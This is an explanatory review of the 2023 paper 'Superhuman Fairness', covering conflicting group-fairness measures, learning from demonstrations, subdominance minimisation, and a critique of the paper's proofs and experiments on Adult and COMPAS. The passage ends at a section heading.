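# Superhuman Fairness: learning decisions that outperform their demonstrations

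## What problem does the paper address, and what does it mean by "superhuman"?

Superhuman fairness is an approach to training classifiers, programs that sort cases into yes and no, to make decisions that are both accurate and fair to different groups of people. Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart introduced it in *Superhuman Fairness* at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Most earlier methods need someone to say in advance how much accuracy to give up for how much fairness. This one starts from past human decisions and trains a classifier to do at least as well as them on accuracy and several fairness measures at once, as often as possible. Nobody has to specify the trade-off, which matters because the usual fairness measures conflict and the people who care about them disagree about which to prioritize.

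### Three fairness conditions that conflict

Suppose a court uses a tool to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend. Here Y = 1 means the defendant reoffends, Ŷ = 1 means the tool flags them, and G is their group, 0 or 1.

Demographic parity asks for the same rate of positive decisions in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 0)

Equalized odds compares only people with the same true outcome. Among those who will reoffend, the tool should flag the same share of each group, and likewise among those who will not:

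P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = 0), for y = 0 and y = 1

Predictive rate parity runs the other way, from decision to outcome. A flag should be equally reliable in both groups, and so should the absence of one:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, G = 1) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = ŷ, G = 0), for ŷ = 0 and ŷ = 1

Real decisions violate these conditions to varying degrees, so Memarrast and colleagues measure the gap between the two sides of each equation. If a condition has two parts, they use the larger gap. They also measure the error rate, for a total of four measures, and smaller values are better for each.

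The conflict between the last two conditions became public in a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the developer, answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the first finding follows from the second. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. Let FNR be the share of reoffenders the tool misses, FPR the share of non-reoffenders it flags, and PPV the share of flags that turn out right. Correct flags then make up p(1 − FNR) of the group, and for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the non-reoffenders, 1 − p of the group,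 gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

In the Florida data behind the dispute, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If a tool's flags are right 60% of the time in both groups and it misses 30% of reoffenders in both, the formula gives false positive rates of about 49% for black defendants and 30% for white defendants. However the tool is designed, it can have equal false positive rates only if the accuracy of its flags or the share of reoffenders it misses differs between the groups.

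Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version that covers risk scores as well as yes/no decisions. They require scores to be calibrated in each group (of the people scored 0.7, 70% should be positives). They also require the average score of positives to be the same in both groups, and likewise for negatives. The core of the proof is that calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate p. If negatives average x and positives average y in both groups, then (1 − p)x + py = p must hold for each group. Two different base rates give two different lines, which cross only at x = 0, y = 1, where prediction is perfect. All three conditions can therefore hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can nearly hold only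 when one of those two cases nearly holds. For yes/no decisions, their conditions amount to equalized odds plus predictive rate parity.

When base rates differ between groups, demographic parity is incompatible with equal error rates and also with equally reliable flags. A group's rate of positive decisions is p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate. Equal error rates therefore produce unequal rates of positive decisions, unless the tool flags reoffenders and non-reoffenders at the same rate, which would make it useless. If groups were flagged at equal rates and the flags were equally reliable, their base rates would have to be equal too.

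### Who sets the trade-off?

Something has to give, then, and the standard response is to put a price on each measure. Memarrast and colleagues take as their example a 2022 method by Hsu and others, which trains a classifier to minimise

prediction loss + w₁ × (demographic parity gap) + w₂ × (equalized odds gap) + w₃ × (predictive rate parity gap)

Once the weights are chosen, the rest is optimisation, but it is hard to say where the weights should come from. Few people could say how many extra errors they would accept to reduce the parity gap by one point, and the answer ought to vary with the use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives some good examples. If a medical screening test only triggers a second look, equal rates of missed cases may matter most. The case for equalising false positive rates is stronger when a flag means detention, because every wrong flag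 locks up someone who would not have reoffended.

Preference elicitation asks a person which of two sets of results is better, repeats the question with new pairs, and tries to infer the weights that would explain the answers. Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo extended the technique to fairness measures in 2020, and their version works with a limited number of noisy answers.

This works for one person. But if three officials decide bail cases together, eliciting each one's weights exactly still leaves three sets of weights and no rule for combining them. Averaging the weights, taking a majority vote, and giving each official a veto are all further choices that the officials may dispute. Memarrast and colleagues rest much of their case on this problem. They worry that arguments over the right trade-off could "delay or completely derail" the use of algorithms, though some readers will think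 public argument should be able to do that. They also concede that where people can state the trade-off, or a researcher can elicit it effectively, a classifier trained directly on it should do better than theirs. Their method is for the remaining cases. It aims to find decisions that all the stakeholders would prefer to the ones humans actually made, which is a more modest goal than finding the best decisions.

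### Imitation and its ceiling

Comparing a classifier with human decisions already treats those decisions as examples. Here the paper borrows from imitation learning, which trains a system from demonstrations of behaviour instead of a stated objective. The field developed around robots and vehicles, but it began with the same problem, that the objective is hard to specify. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng point out that a driver balances following distance, speed, lane choice, pedestrians and more. They could drive but did not believe they could write down how much weight to give each factor, so demonstrating good driving was easier than specifying it.

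A demonstration is one drive in their setting, but in Superhuman Fairness it is a vector of yes/no decisions on a set of cases, because a parity gap can't be computed from a single decision.

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which means predicting what the demonstrator would do in a given situation and doing that. Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) observe in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* that with many noisy demonstrators, this generally produces, at best, the most common action. For example, if most loan officers make the same mistake, a model that imitates them will make it too.

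Abbeel and Ng instead modelled the demonstrator's goals, an approach known as inverse reinforcement learning. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights, and looked for behaviour whose expected feature totals match the expert's. Equal totals mean equal reward whatever the weights are, so the learner doesn't have to find them. But equal reward also means that the learner does no better than the expert. When the demonstrations come from many people, the learner only matches their average reward.

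Ziebart's 2008 maximum entropy method also matches features, and adds a model of human error in which a demonstration becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. A system can learn the cost weights under that model and then minimise the learned cost more thoroughly than any human did, so it may in practice outperform the demonstrators. Nothing guarantees this, and Ziebart and colleagues described the method in 2022 as particularly sensitive to outliers. A few poor demonstrations that do not fit the error model can greatly change what it learns.

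Matching an average sometimes works well. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia consider teachers whose goals are random perturbations of one underlying goal, and find that feature matching then gives behaviour close to optimal for that goal. Officials who sincerely disagree about fairness hardly fit this assumption of a shared underlying goal.

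*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) removed the upper limit by assuming that the learner also knows whether each feature is good or bad. It treats learning as a game in which the learner picks behaviour and an opponent picks the non-negative feature weights least favourable to the learner. The learner maximises its lead over the expert in that worst case. Apart from estimation error, the lead is never negative, and it is positive whenever some available behaviour improves on the expert in every feature. However, the benchmark is still the demonstrations' average. Ziebart and colleagues object that when demonstrations vary widely in quality, beating the average guarantees little about how the learner compares with the good ones.

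### Beating demonstrations one at a time

Their 2022 paper therefore drops the average and compares the learner with each demonstration separately. It uses Pareto dominance, in which one set of results dominates another if it is no worse on every measure and better on at least one. This comparison needs no weights. If a classifier is no worse than a demonstration on every measure, anyone who wants each measure to be lower has no reason to prefer the demonstration, however they weigh the measures. This holds even if every demonstrator had different priorities, so it suits the example of the three bail officials.

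Memarrast and colleagues carry the idea over to fairness. Write f₁, f₂ and so on for the measures, ŷ for the classifier's decisions and ỹ for a demonstration drawn at random from the human process. The classifier is γ-superhuman if

P( fₖ(ŷ) ≤ fₖ(ỹ) for every measure k ) ≥ γ

The inequality allows ties, so a classifier meets the definition if it is at least as good on every measure. This is slightly weaker than dominance, though exact ties are rare when the measures vary continuously.

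A small example shows how this differs from matching the average. It uses two measures, and three demonstrations represent the whole human process.

| Demonstration | Error rate | Parity gap | Classifier at (0.21, 0.05) | Average at (0.247, 0.103) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.10 | Loses on error | Loses on both |
| B | 0.24 | 0.06 | Wins on both | Loses on both |
| C | 0.30 | 0.15 | Wins on both | Wins on both |

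The classifier beats two of the three demonstrations, so it is 67%-superhuman. A learner that matched the average would beat only C, making it 33%-superhuman, and both A and B would dominate it. This is partly because C is bad on every measure and makes the average worse. Removing C would not help, though, because the average of A and B is (0.22, 0.08), which beats neither of them.

The failure against A shows how strict the definition is. The classifier makes one more error per hundred cases than A but halves the parity gap. On a weighted sum of the two measures, A is better only for someone who weighs error more than five times as heavily as the gap. Everyone else prefers the classifier, yet the comparison still counts as a failure. γ is therefore a lower bound on how often a stakeholder who wants all the measures low will prefer the classifier, and the actual rate may be much higher.

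"Superhuman" also means less here than it does for chess programs. The standard depends on who supplied the demonstrations, and it is easy to meet if they were careless. But the humans themselves also score low on it. In the example, A and B each beat C and neither beats the other, so no one beats more than one set of decisions in three. When people trade the measures off differently, hardly any of them dominate each other, so a classifier can have a γ that is high compared with the humans' own without being very good on any single measure.

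To reach 100% in the example, a classifier would need an error rate no higher than A's and a parity gap no larger than B's, and there may be no such classifier. Each new demonstration can only shrink the region of results that beat all of them, and Ziebart and colleagues note in their 2022 conference slides that this region can become empty. Training therefore minimizes a softer objective, subdominance, which penalizes the classifier for how far it falls short of beating each demonstration by a margin.

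The January 2023 preprint of *Superhuman Fairness* describes human decision makers as well-intentioned but prone to error, and assumes that their choices reflect the trade-off they want. The ICML version opens with several stakeholders who hold different notions of fairness, and thanks the reviewers in its acknowledgements for help with the framing. The new framing suits the definition of "superhuman" better, because stakeholders who disagree have no common trade-off to infer. If they shared one and merely executed it badly, one could try to infer and optimise it, and dominance would look like an unnecessarily demanding goal. However, the ICML version still lists among its limitations the assumption that demonstrations are well-intentioned, noisy reflections of the trade-offs people want, and its experiments use synthetic decision makers and include no disagreeing stakeholders.

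## How does the method learn to beat its demonstrations?

The share of demonstrations that the classifier at least matches on every measure, γ, is hard to maximise directly because it moves in jumps. In the example with three demonstrations, the classifier's error rate of 0.21 lost only to A's 0.20. Cutting the error rate to 0.205 would be progress, but γ would stay at 67% until the error rate reached 0.20, and then rise to 100%. Training improves a classifier by small steps, and γ usually doesn't show which steps help. It also treats narrow and wide wins the same. Ziebart and colleagues look for wins by a margin because behaviour that beats every training demonstration may still lose to new ones from the same people.

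### A penalty for falling short

Subdominance replaces the count of defeats with a penalty that changes gradually. For one demonstration ỹ and one measure fₖ, it is

[ αₖ (fₖ(ŷ) − fₖ(ỹ)) + 1 ]₊

where [x]₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The total penalty adds this up over the measures and averages it over the demonstrations.

The difference fₖ(ŷ) − fₖ(ỹ) is positive when the classifier does worse than the demonstration on measure k. The hinge loss turns this difference into a penalty, max(0, αₖ(fₖ(ŷ) − fₖ(ỹ)) + 1), where αₖ is the slope. A tie gives a penalty of 1, and the penalty reaches zero only when the classifier is better by at least the margin, 1/αₖ. Improving beyond the margin doesn't lower the penalty further, so a large lead over one demonstration can't offset a loss to another, and a small parity gap can't offset a high error rate. A weighted sum of the measures would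 allow both.

If the classifier is worse than a demonstration on any measure, that demonstration's penalty is more than 1. The average penalty is therefore never below the failure rate, 1 − γ, which is the share of demonstrations that beat the classifier on at least one measure. Reducing the average penalty lowers an upper bound on the failure rate.

Nobody has to choose the slopes. For each measure, the method uses whichever α makes the penalty smallest. A steep slope asks for only a thin margin but makes losses expensive, while a shallow one makes losses cheap but asks for a margin so wide that many demonstrations fall inside it. As a function of α the penalty consists of straight pieces, so its minimum lies at a corner, where some demonstration sits exactly on the edge of the margin. *Superhuman Fairness* turns this into a rule. Sort the demonstrations from best to worst on the measure,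 and find the smallest m for which the best m average at least as high as the classifier's own result. The m-th demonstration then sets the slope:

α = 1 / (fₖ(m-th demonstration) − fₖ(ŷ))

For the error rate, A's 0.20 is below the classifier's 0.21, but the average of A and B is 0.22, which is above it. B therefore sets the slope, at 1/(0.24 − 0.21), or about 33.3. For the parity gap, B is the best demonstration and its 0.06 exceeds the classifier's 0.05, so B sets the slope again, at 1/(0.06 − 0.05) = 100.

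| Demonstration | Error rate | Penalty on error | Parity gap | Penalty on parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 1.33 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B | 0.24 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| C | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Average | 0.247 | 0.44 | 0.103 | 0 |

The total is 0.44, while the true failure rate is 1/3. If the error rate falls to 0.205, the total drops to 0.38, so the penalty reflects the improvement that γ did not.

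The full objective also adds λ times the sum of the slopes, which this calculation leaves out. This term penalizes small margins. Without it, a very large slope could reduce the loss on error to zero for a classifier with an error rate just below 0.20, even though its lead over A would be too small to rely on with new demonstrations.

The learned slopes also keep the choice of units from affecting the penalty. If someone reports error in percentage points instead of as a fraction, α becomes a hundred times smaller and the penalty stays the same (again ignoring λ). Like other methods, this one still trades the measures off against each other, at a rate set by the slopes. That rate depends on the spread of the demonstrations and the classifier's current position among them.

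### Which demonstrations count

A demonstration is a support vector on a measure if the classifier does not beat it on that measure by more than the margin, that is, if fₖ(ỹ) ≤ fₖ(ŷ) + 1/αₖ. The term comes from support vector machines, classifiers whose decision boundary depends only on the training examples at or inside their margin. In the example, A and B are support vectors on error, B is also one on parity, and C is not one on either measure.

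Suppose C had been far worse, with an error rate of 0.50 and a parity gap of 0.40. Both slopes and the total penalty would stay the same, but the average of the three demonstrations would move from (0.247, 0.103) to (0.313, 0.187), and a learner that matched averages would match this worse one. This is why Ziebart and colleagues say their method effectively ignores low-quality demonstrations, while earlier methods needed someone to clean the data first.

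The method resists low-quality demonstrations only if they are bad on every measure, and not if they score well on one for a trivial reason. For example, a fourth official, D, who flags nobody might have an error rate of 0.45, but D's parity gap would be exactly zero because both groups are flagged at the same rate of 0%. No classifier can beat that by any margin. With D in the data, the slope on parity falls from 100 to 20 and the average parity penalty rises from 0 to 0.70, so training would push hard for a smaller gap because of D.

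A different problem arises when the classifier starts out badly. If its error rate is 0.25, slightly worse than the demonstrations' average of 0.247, no m satisfies the rule and the best slope is zero. The penalty on error is then 1, and it would also be 1 at an error rate of 0.40, so the penalty does not push the error rate down. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025), which applies subdominance to simulated robots and video-game controls, warns about this problem and suggests starting from a policy already trained on the demonstrations or keeping the slopes above zero.

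### The training loop

The classifier gives each case a probability of a yes decision, which depends on its parameters θ. One round of training goes as follows.

1. For each demonstration, draw a vector of yes/no decisions from the classifier on the same cases.
2. Compute the error rate and the fairness gaps of the drawn decisions, using the true outcomes and group memberships.
3. For each measure, sort the demonstrations and set the slope by the rule above.
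4. Add up the penalties to get a total, Γ(ŷ), for each drawn vector.
5. Change θ so that vectors with low totals become more likely.

The last step needs some care, because a parity gap depends on definite decisions, and a slight change in θ either leaves a definite decision alone or flips it. There is no slope to follow. The probability of drawing a particular vector does change smoothly with θ, however, and so does the expected penalty, which is the sum of P(ŷ)Γ(ŷ) over all possible vectors. Since ∇P = P ∇log P, the gradient of that sum is itself an average over draws from the classifier:

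∇ E[Γ(ŷ)] = E[ Γ(ŷ) ∇log P(ŷ) ]

The N vectors drawn in the first step give an estimate of it, and the update is

θ ← θ − (η/N) Σᵢ Γ(ŷᵢ) ∇log P(ŷᵢ)

where η is the step size. Reinforcement learning uses the same device under the name policy gradient. The penalty never has to be differentiable, so the method can take any measure that someone can compute from a set of decisions.

Suppose one draw is at (0.21, 0.05) and another at (0.23, 0.07). The first has a total penalty of 0.44 and the second 1.21, so the update pushes the second draw's probability down harder. In the experiments the classifier is a logistic regression, where ∇log P(ŷ) is the attributes of the people flagged in that draw minus the attributes the classifier would flag on average. If draws that flag unusually many people with long records tend to have high penalties, the update lowers the weight on long records.

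The update needs a minus sign, because a plus would make the worst decisions more likely. The January 2023 preprint of *Superhuman Fairness* prints a plus, as does *Distributionally-Robust and Specification-Robust Fairness for Machine Learning* (Memarrast, 2023), a doctoral thesis that reprints the method. Both derivations call for gradient descent, so the plus looks like a notation error.

Training requires the true outcome for every case, which is hard to get in a setting like bail, where nobody observes what a detained defendant would have done if released. It also requires group membership to compute the gaps between groups, but the trained classifier doesn't need it as an input.

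The individual human decisions play almost no part, because a demonstration enters the penalty only through its error rate and its fairness gaps. If two officials detained entirely different people but had the same four numbers, swapping one official's decisions for the other's would change nothing. The classifier learns whom to flag from the true outcomes, and the humans only set the standard it has to reach, so it imitates them much less closely than behavioural cloning would.

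### The difference from the 2022 method

The earlier method, by Ziebart and colleagues, used the same penalty but learned a cost function with one weight per measure. In each round, they computed the behaviour that minimised the weighted cost, compared it with the demonstrations, and raised the weights on measures where the behaviour fell short. The behaviour was therefore always the best possible for some set of weights. *Superhuman Fairness* drops the cost function and adjusts the classifier directly.

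This can change the result. Say the human decisions all cluster around an error rate of 0.27 and a parity gap of 0.08, and only three classifiers are available:

- X, at (0.20, 0.10), loses on parity.
- Y, at (0.30, 0.02), loses on error.
- Z, at (0.26, 0.07), beats the humans on both.

No choice of weights selects Z. The midpoint between X and Y is (0.25, 0.06), which is better than Z on both measures, so under any weights at least one of X and Y has a lower weighted cost than Z. A method that minimizes a weighted cost therefore never finds the one superhuman classifier. More generally, Shah and colleagues call the learned cost function a bottleneck that can keep a system from outperforming its demonstrations. The drawback of the direct method is that it produces no cost function to inspect or reuse on a new task.

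### What the theorems guarantee

*Superhuman Fairness* offers a bound on how well the classifier will do against new demonstrations. If N training demonstrations are independent draws from the same human process, and the classifier minimises subdominance on them, then on average it is γ-superhuman with

γ = 1 − (number of demonstrations that are support vectors on any measure) / N

The argument is a thought experiment about leaving out one demonstration, retraining, and testing the new classifier on the one left out. If that demonstration was not a support vector, it added no penalty, so retraining should give the same classifier, which still beats it. If it was a support vector, it counts as a loss, which is the worst case. The share of losses across all demonstrations is a nearly unbiased estimate of the failure rate on new demonstrations.

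In the example, A and B are support vectors, so the bound is only 1/3, although the classifier beats two of the three demonstrations. With more data, the bound can be higher. Fifty demonstrations with five support vectors would give 90%. The bound can never reach 100%, because the rule for α always leaves at least one demonstration on the edge of the margin. If the classifier is worse than average on even one measure, α is zero for that measure, every demonstration counts as a support vector, and the bound is zero. The bound holds on average over repeated draws of the training set, so a particular classifier can fall below it.

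The weak point in the argument is the claim that retraining gives the same classifier. Removing C doesn't change the current solution's penalty, but it might lower the penalty of a very different solution that did worse than C, and that solution could now have the lowest total penalty. Memarrast and colleagues use quasiconvexity to rule this out. A function is quasiconvex if its value anywhere on the line between two points is never higher than the larger of its values at those points. Their Theorem 3.3 states that the total penalty, with each slope at its best value, is quasiconvex in the measures. They conclude that there are no local optima to get stuck in.

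The proof correctly shows that the penalty on each measure is quasiconvex, since it never falls as that measure gets worse. It then treats the sum of these penalties as quasiconvex too, which does not follow, as the running example shows. A classifier at (0.19, 0.12) beats every demonstration on error but is worse than average on parity, for a total penalty of 0 + 1 = 1. One at (0.26, 0.05) has the opposite profile and also totals 1. Halfway between them, at (0.225, 0.085), the total is 0.71 + 0.72 = 1.43. Because the penalty is higher between the two points than at either one, training could settle near one while a better solution lies near the other. The total would be convex if the slopes were fixed in advance, but the method learns them. The bound may still be a reasonable rule of thumb, but given the gap in its proof, a test on held-out demonstrations is better evidence.

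Even if we accept the theorem, the bound also requires the set of achievable results to be convex, meaning that if two combinations of error and fairness gaps are achievable, so is every combination on the line between them. Shah and colleagues include the same condition when they restate the bound. Tossing a coin for each person to decide which of two classifiers to use does not guarantee convexity. It averages error rates and rates of positive decisions, but it can break predictive rate parity. Suppose one classifier flags 90 people in group 0 and 10 in group 1, and 80% of its flags are right in each group. Another flags 10 people in group 0 and 90 in group 1, and 50% of its flags are right in each group. Neither classifier has a gap in the reliability of its flags. With the coin, about 77% of flags are right in group 0 and 53% in group 1, a gap of 24 points.

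The bound also assumes that training finds the global minimum, which Memarrast and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic for complex models such as multilayer neural networks. When the achievable set is convex, every undominated result is optimal for some set of weights, so the 2022 method's learned cost function would not have ruled any of them out. Direct training therefore helps most when the set is not convex, but the bound does not cover those cases.

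Minimising the penalty perfectly might still not give the highest γ. Ziebart and colleagues considered two versions of subdominance, one that adds up the shortfalls across measures and one that takes only the largest. They proved that with unlimited data and freedom to rescale the measures, the largest-shortfall version maximises γ, while the sum maximises the total of the separate win rates on each measure. The two versions can favour different classifiers. A classifier that beats every demonstration on error and 60% of them on parity has win rates totalling 1.6 and a γ of 60%. Another that beats the same 75% of demonstrations on both measures has win rates totalling only 1.5, but a γ of 75%. *Superhuman Fairness* uses the sum, so it tends to favour the first.

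The guarantee to stakeholders, Corollary 3.6, does not depend on any of this because it takes γ as given. It states that γ is a lower bound on how often a stakeholder will find the classifier at least as good as the humans. It covers any stakeholder whose cost function depends only on the measures and rises only if at least one measure rises. The cost function need not be a weighted sum, so the guarantee also covers an official who ignores parity gaps below 0.05 and objects strongly to larger ones.

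The guarantee does not cover someone who wants one group to fare worse. Memarrast and colleagues count this as a benefit, since it may keep such people from getting their way. But the guarantee also fails for people with good concerns that the measures leave out. An official who worries about defendants losing their jobs while in detention cannot tell from γ whether the classifier would make those job losses more or less common.

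## Did it beat its demonstrations in the fairness experiments?

Existing fair classifiers produced all the demonstrations in the *Superhuman Fairness* experiments, so the results show how well the method beats other algorithms and are only indirect evidence about whether it would beat human decisions. Memarrast and colleagues list a test on human decisions as future work.

### How the experiments worked

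The experiments used two standard fairness datasets. Adult has census records for 45,222 people, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, with gender as the group. COMPAS has 6,172 defendants from the Florida data behind the ProPublica dispute, and the task is to predict who will reoffend, with race as the group. Memarrast and colleagues set aside a random half of each dataset for testing. They then used the other half to make 50 demonstrations, repeating these steps each time:

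1. Split the training half at random into two equal parts.
2. Train an existing fair classifier on one part.
3. Use it to decide the cases in the other part. Those decisions are the demonstration.

Each demonstration covers about 11,300 people on Adult and 1,540 on COMPAS. One algorithm with one goal made all 50 demonstrations for each dataset, so without added noise they differ mainly because of the random splits. Decisions made by 50 different officials would probably vary much more. Any two demonstrations also share about half their cases on average, so they are not the independent draws that the theoretical bound assumes.

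For Adult, the demonstrator was a 2016 post-processing method by Hardt, Price and Srebro. It adjusts a trained classifier's decisions separately for each group, here to equalise the rates of positive decisions. For COMPAS, the demonstrator was a 2020 method by Rezaei and others, including Memarrast and Ziebart. It trains a classifier to do well on a worst-case version of the data, here with equalized odds as the constraint. A second round of experiments imitated human error by randomly flipping 20% of the outcomes and group memberships before making the demonstrations.

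The new method trained a logistic regression to beat these demonstrations on error rate and the three fairness gaps. Memarrast and colleagues compared it with five baselines, each trained on the whole training half. Two use post-processing, one for demographic parity and one for equalized odds. Two use the Rezaei method (called "log-loss" below) with the same two aims. The fifth is the weighted-sum method by Hsu and others.

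### How many demonstrations did each method beat?

The table gives the share of the 50 demonstrations that each method beat on all four measures.

| Method | Adult, no noise | Adult, 20% noise | COMPAS, no noise | COMPAS, 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman Fairness | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Weighted sum | 42% | 0% | 18% | 18% |
| Post-processing, parity | 16% | 86% | 100% | 80% |
| Post-processing, equalized odds | 0% | 66% | 100% | 88% |
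| Log-loss, parity | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Log-loss, equalized odds | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The new method comes first in three columns and ties with both post-processing baselines in the other. Its scores on the test half show that its lead is much more convincing on Adult than on COMPAS. Smaller is better throughout:

| Method | Error rate | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Predictive rate gap |
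|---|---|---|---|---|
| **COMPAS, no noise** | | | | |
| Superhuman Fairness | 0.3668 | 0.0406 | 0.1247 | 0.1712 |
| Weighted sum | 0.4347 | 0.0058 | 0.0695 | 0.1616 |
| Post-processing, parity | 0.3460 | 0.0104 | 0.0770 | 0.1737 |
| Post-processing, equalized odds | 0.3634 | 0.0412 | 0.0602 | 0.1510 |
| **Adult, 20% noise** | | | | |
| Superhuman Fairness | 0.1937 | 0.0310 | 0.0093 | 0.1760 |
| Weighted sum | 0.3157 | 0.0132 | 0.0225 | 0.2092 |
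| Post-processing, parity | 0.2265 | 0.1442 | 0.0879 | 0.2304 |
| Post-processing, equalized odds | 0.2176 | 0.1572 | 0.1396 | 0.1451 |

On noise-free COMPAS, post-processing for equalized odds is better than the new method on three measures and worse on parity by 0.0006, roughly the effect of changing one person's decision. Post-processing for parity is also better on three measures and slightly worse on the fourth. Based on these scores, there is little reason to choose the new method.

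Memarrast and colleagues write that their method outperforms post-processing for parity on all the fairness measures but has a slightly higher error rate. Their scores don't match this claim on either noise-free dataset. On COMPAS, post-processing has smaller gaps in parity and equalized odds. On Adult, the new method is better on all four measures, including error (0.2109 against 0.2125).

Some of these differences are small enough to be sampling noise. The COMPAS test half has 3,086 people, so an error rate near 0.36 has a standard error of about 0.009. The paper reports no error bars or repeated test splits.

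On noisy Adult, the new method has the lowest error rate of all six methods and beats post-processing for parity on every measure. Its parity gap is larger than the weighted-sum method's, but that method is wrong on nearly a third of cases, while predicting that nobody earns more than $50,000 would be wrong on only about a quarter. Both log-loss baselines also do worse than that simple prediction on Adult, even without noise, so beating them is not much of an achievement.

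### Why the COMPAS demonstrations were easy to beat

Three different methods each beat all 50 noise-free COMPAS demonstrations, which suggests that the demonstrations were easy to beat. The learned hinge slopes support this. The slope on equalized odds was 3.15, so the margin was 1/3.15, or about 0.32. Some demonstration always lies at the edge of the margin, so at least one had an equalized odds gap about 0.32 larger than the classifier's. If the classifier's gap was about the same in training as in testing, that demonstration's gap was over 0.4, meaning that the rate of correct or false flags differed between the groups by more than 40 percentage points.

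This is strange, because the algorithm that made these demonstrations used equalized odds as its constraint. The same algorithm, run as a baseline, had a gap of only 0.03 on the test half. The baseline had twice as much training data, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference, which Memarrast and colleagues do not discuss.

The weighted-sum method's 18% on noise-free COMPAS also reflects the demonstrations more than the method's fairness. All three of its fairness gaps are smaller than the new method's, and the new method beat every demonstration on every measure. The weighted-sum method must therefore have beaten every demonstration on all three fairness measures too, and lost to the other 82% only on error. The same classifier could have scored 100% against less accurate demonstrations.

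### Inconsistencies in the reported numbers

The 96% for noise-free Adult conflicts with the results for the individual measures. Memarrast and colleagues report that the classifier beat 98% of demonstrations on error, 94% on parity and 100% on each of the other two measures. A classifier that beats 47 of 50 demonstrations on parity can't beat 48 on all four measures. If the separate shares are correct, the joint share is 92% or 94%, depending on whether the failures on error and parity were on different demonstrations or overlapped. At least one of the published figures is therefore wrong, but this hardly changes the comparison with the baselines, the best of which reached 42%.

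Memarrast's thesis does not resolve the conflict, because its table of noise-free results repeats the noisy results exactly. Several scores for noisy Adult also changed without explanation between the January 2023 preprint of *Superhuman Fairness* and the ICML version, but the shares of demonstrations beaten stayed the same. The scores and shares in the ICML version could both be right, since a score can change without crossing any demonstration's score, or someone may have updated one table and forgotten the other.

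The thesis adds a test on noise-free Adult with five measures: error rate, demographic parity, equalized odds, and the gaps in false negative and false positive rates. It plots the results but doesn't give the share of demonstrations beaten on all five measures at once. The measures also overlap, because shrinking the gaps in false negative and false positive rates also shrinks the equalized odds gap. The test leaves out predictive rate parity, which conflicts with equalized odds, so it provides little evidence of how well the method would handle more conflicting goals.

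### What the noise shows

Memarrast and colleagues report that a little noise in the demonstrations is enough for their method to beat all of them. The main reason is that noise makes the demonstrations worse. When noise was added on Adult, the method's parity gap grew from 0.0259 to 0.0310, making it slightly less fair by this measure, yet the share of demonstrations it beat on parity rose from 94% to 100%.

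The noise hurts post-processing in particular because that method adjusts decisions group by group. If a fifth of the group labels are wrong, it equalises the rates of positive decisions between two mixed groups, and the adjustments no longer work for the real groups. Its parity gap on Adult rose from 0.03 to 0.14 when it trained on noisy data. The same algorithm produced the Adult demonstrations, so the noise made them worse on the measure where they had been strongest.

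Two further tests, both labeled Adult in the thesis, gradually increased the noise, to 10% for demonstrations made by post-processing and to 8% for those made by the log-loss method. The lowest plotted win rate is about 86% with post-processing but around 40% with log-loss, so on at least one measure the classifier apparently lost to more than half of the cleanest log-loss demonstrations. The main tables contain no such case because they use post-processing for Adult and log-loss only for COMPAS. The method's success without noise therefore depends a good deal on which method produces the demonstrations.

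Random flips are also a poor model of human error. An official usually knows which group a defendant belongs to, and is more likely to consistently overestimate one group's risk than to make mistakes evenly in both directions. Consistent mistakes could give a demonstration a high error rate but a small gap on some fairness measure, which would make it much harder to beat on every measure.

### Did the new method have cleaner data than the baselines?

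In the noisy experiments, Memarrast and colleagues trained the baselines on data with the same 20% noise. They do not say whether they computed their own method's four measures from noisy or clean outcome and group labels. Clean labels would have given their method a large advantage, because the baselines learned from some wrong labels.

The README for the *Superhuman Fairness* code describes an option that adds noise to "the protected attribute and predicted label of the demonstrations". It mentions no noise in the learner's own labels, which suggests, but does not prove, that those labels stayed clean. The error rates on Adult also suggest this, since the new method's fell from 0.2109 to 0.1937 in the noisy experiment, while the weighted-sum method's rose from 0.1957 to 0.3157.

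The README and the paper also differ on where the noise was added. According to the paper, it was added to the data that trained the demonstrators. According to the README, it was added to the demonstrators' decisions, which would raise their error rate much more. If a demonstrator is wrong 21% of the time and a fifth of the decisions are then flipped, the new error rate is 0.8 × 0.21 + 0.2 × 0.79, or about 33%. The learned slope on error for noisy Adult was 29.63, which gives a margin of about 0.03. The classifier's error rate was 0.19, so some demonstration was wrong about 23% of the time, which fits the paper's account better.

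Cleaner labels can't explain the whole advantage on Adult. Even when the weighted-sum method trained on clean data, in the noise-free experiment, it scored worse on all four measures than the new method did in the noisy experiment. However, the two experiments used different demonstrations. A direct test would give every method the same clean labels and add noise only to the demonstrations.

### Problems with the datasets

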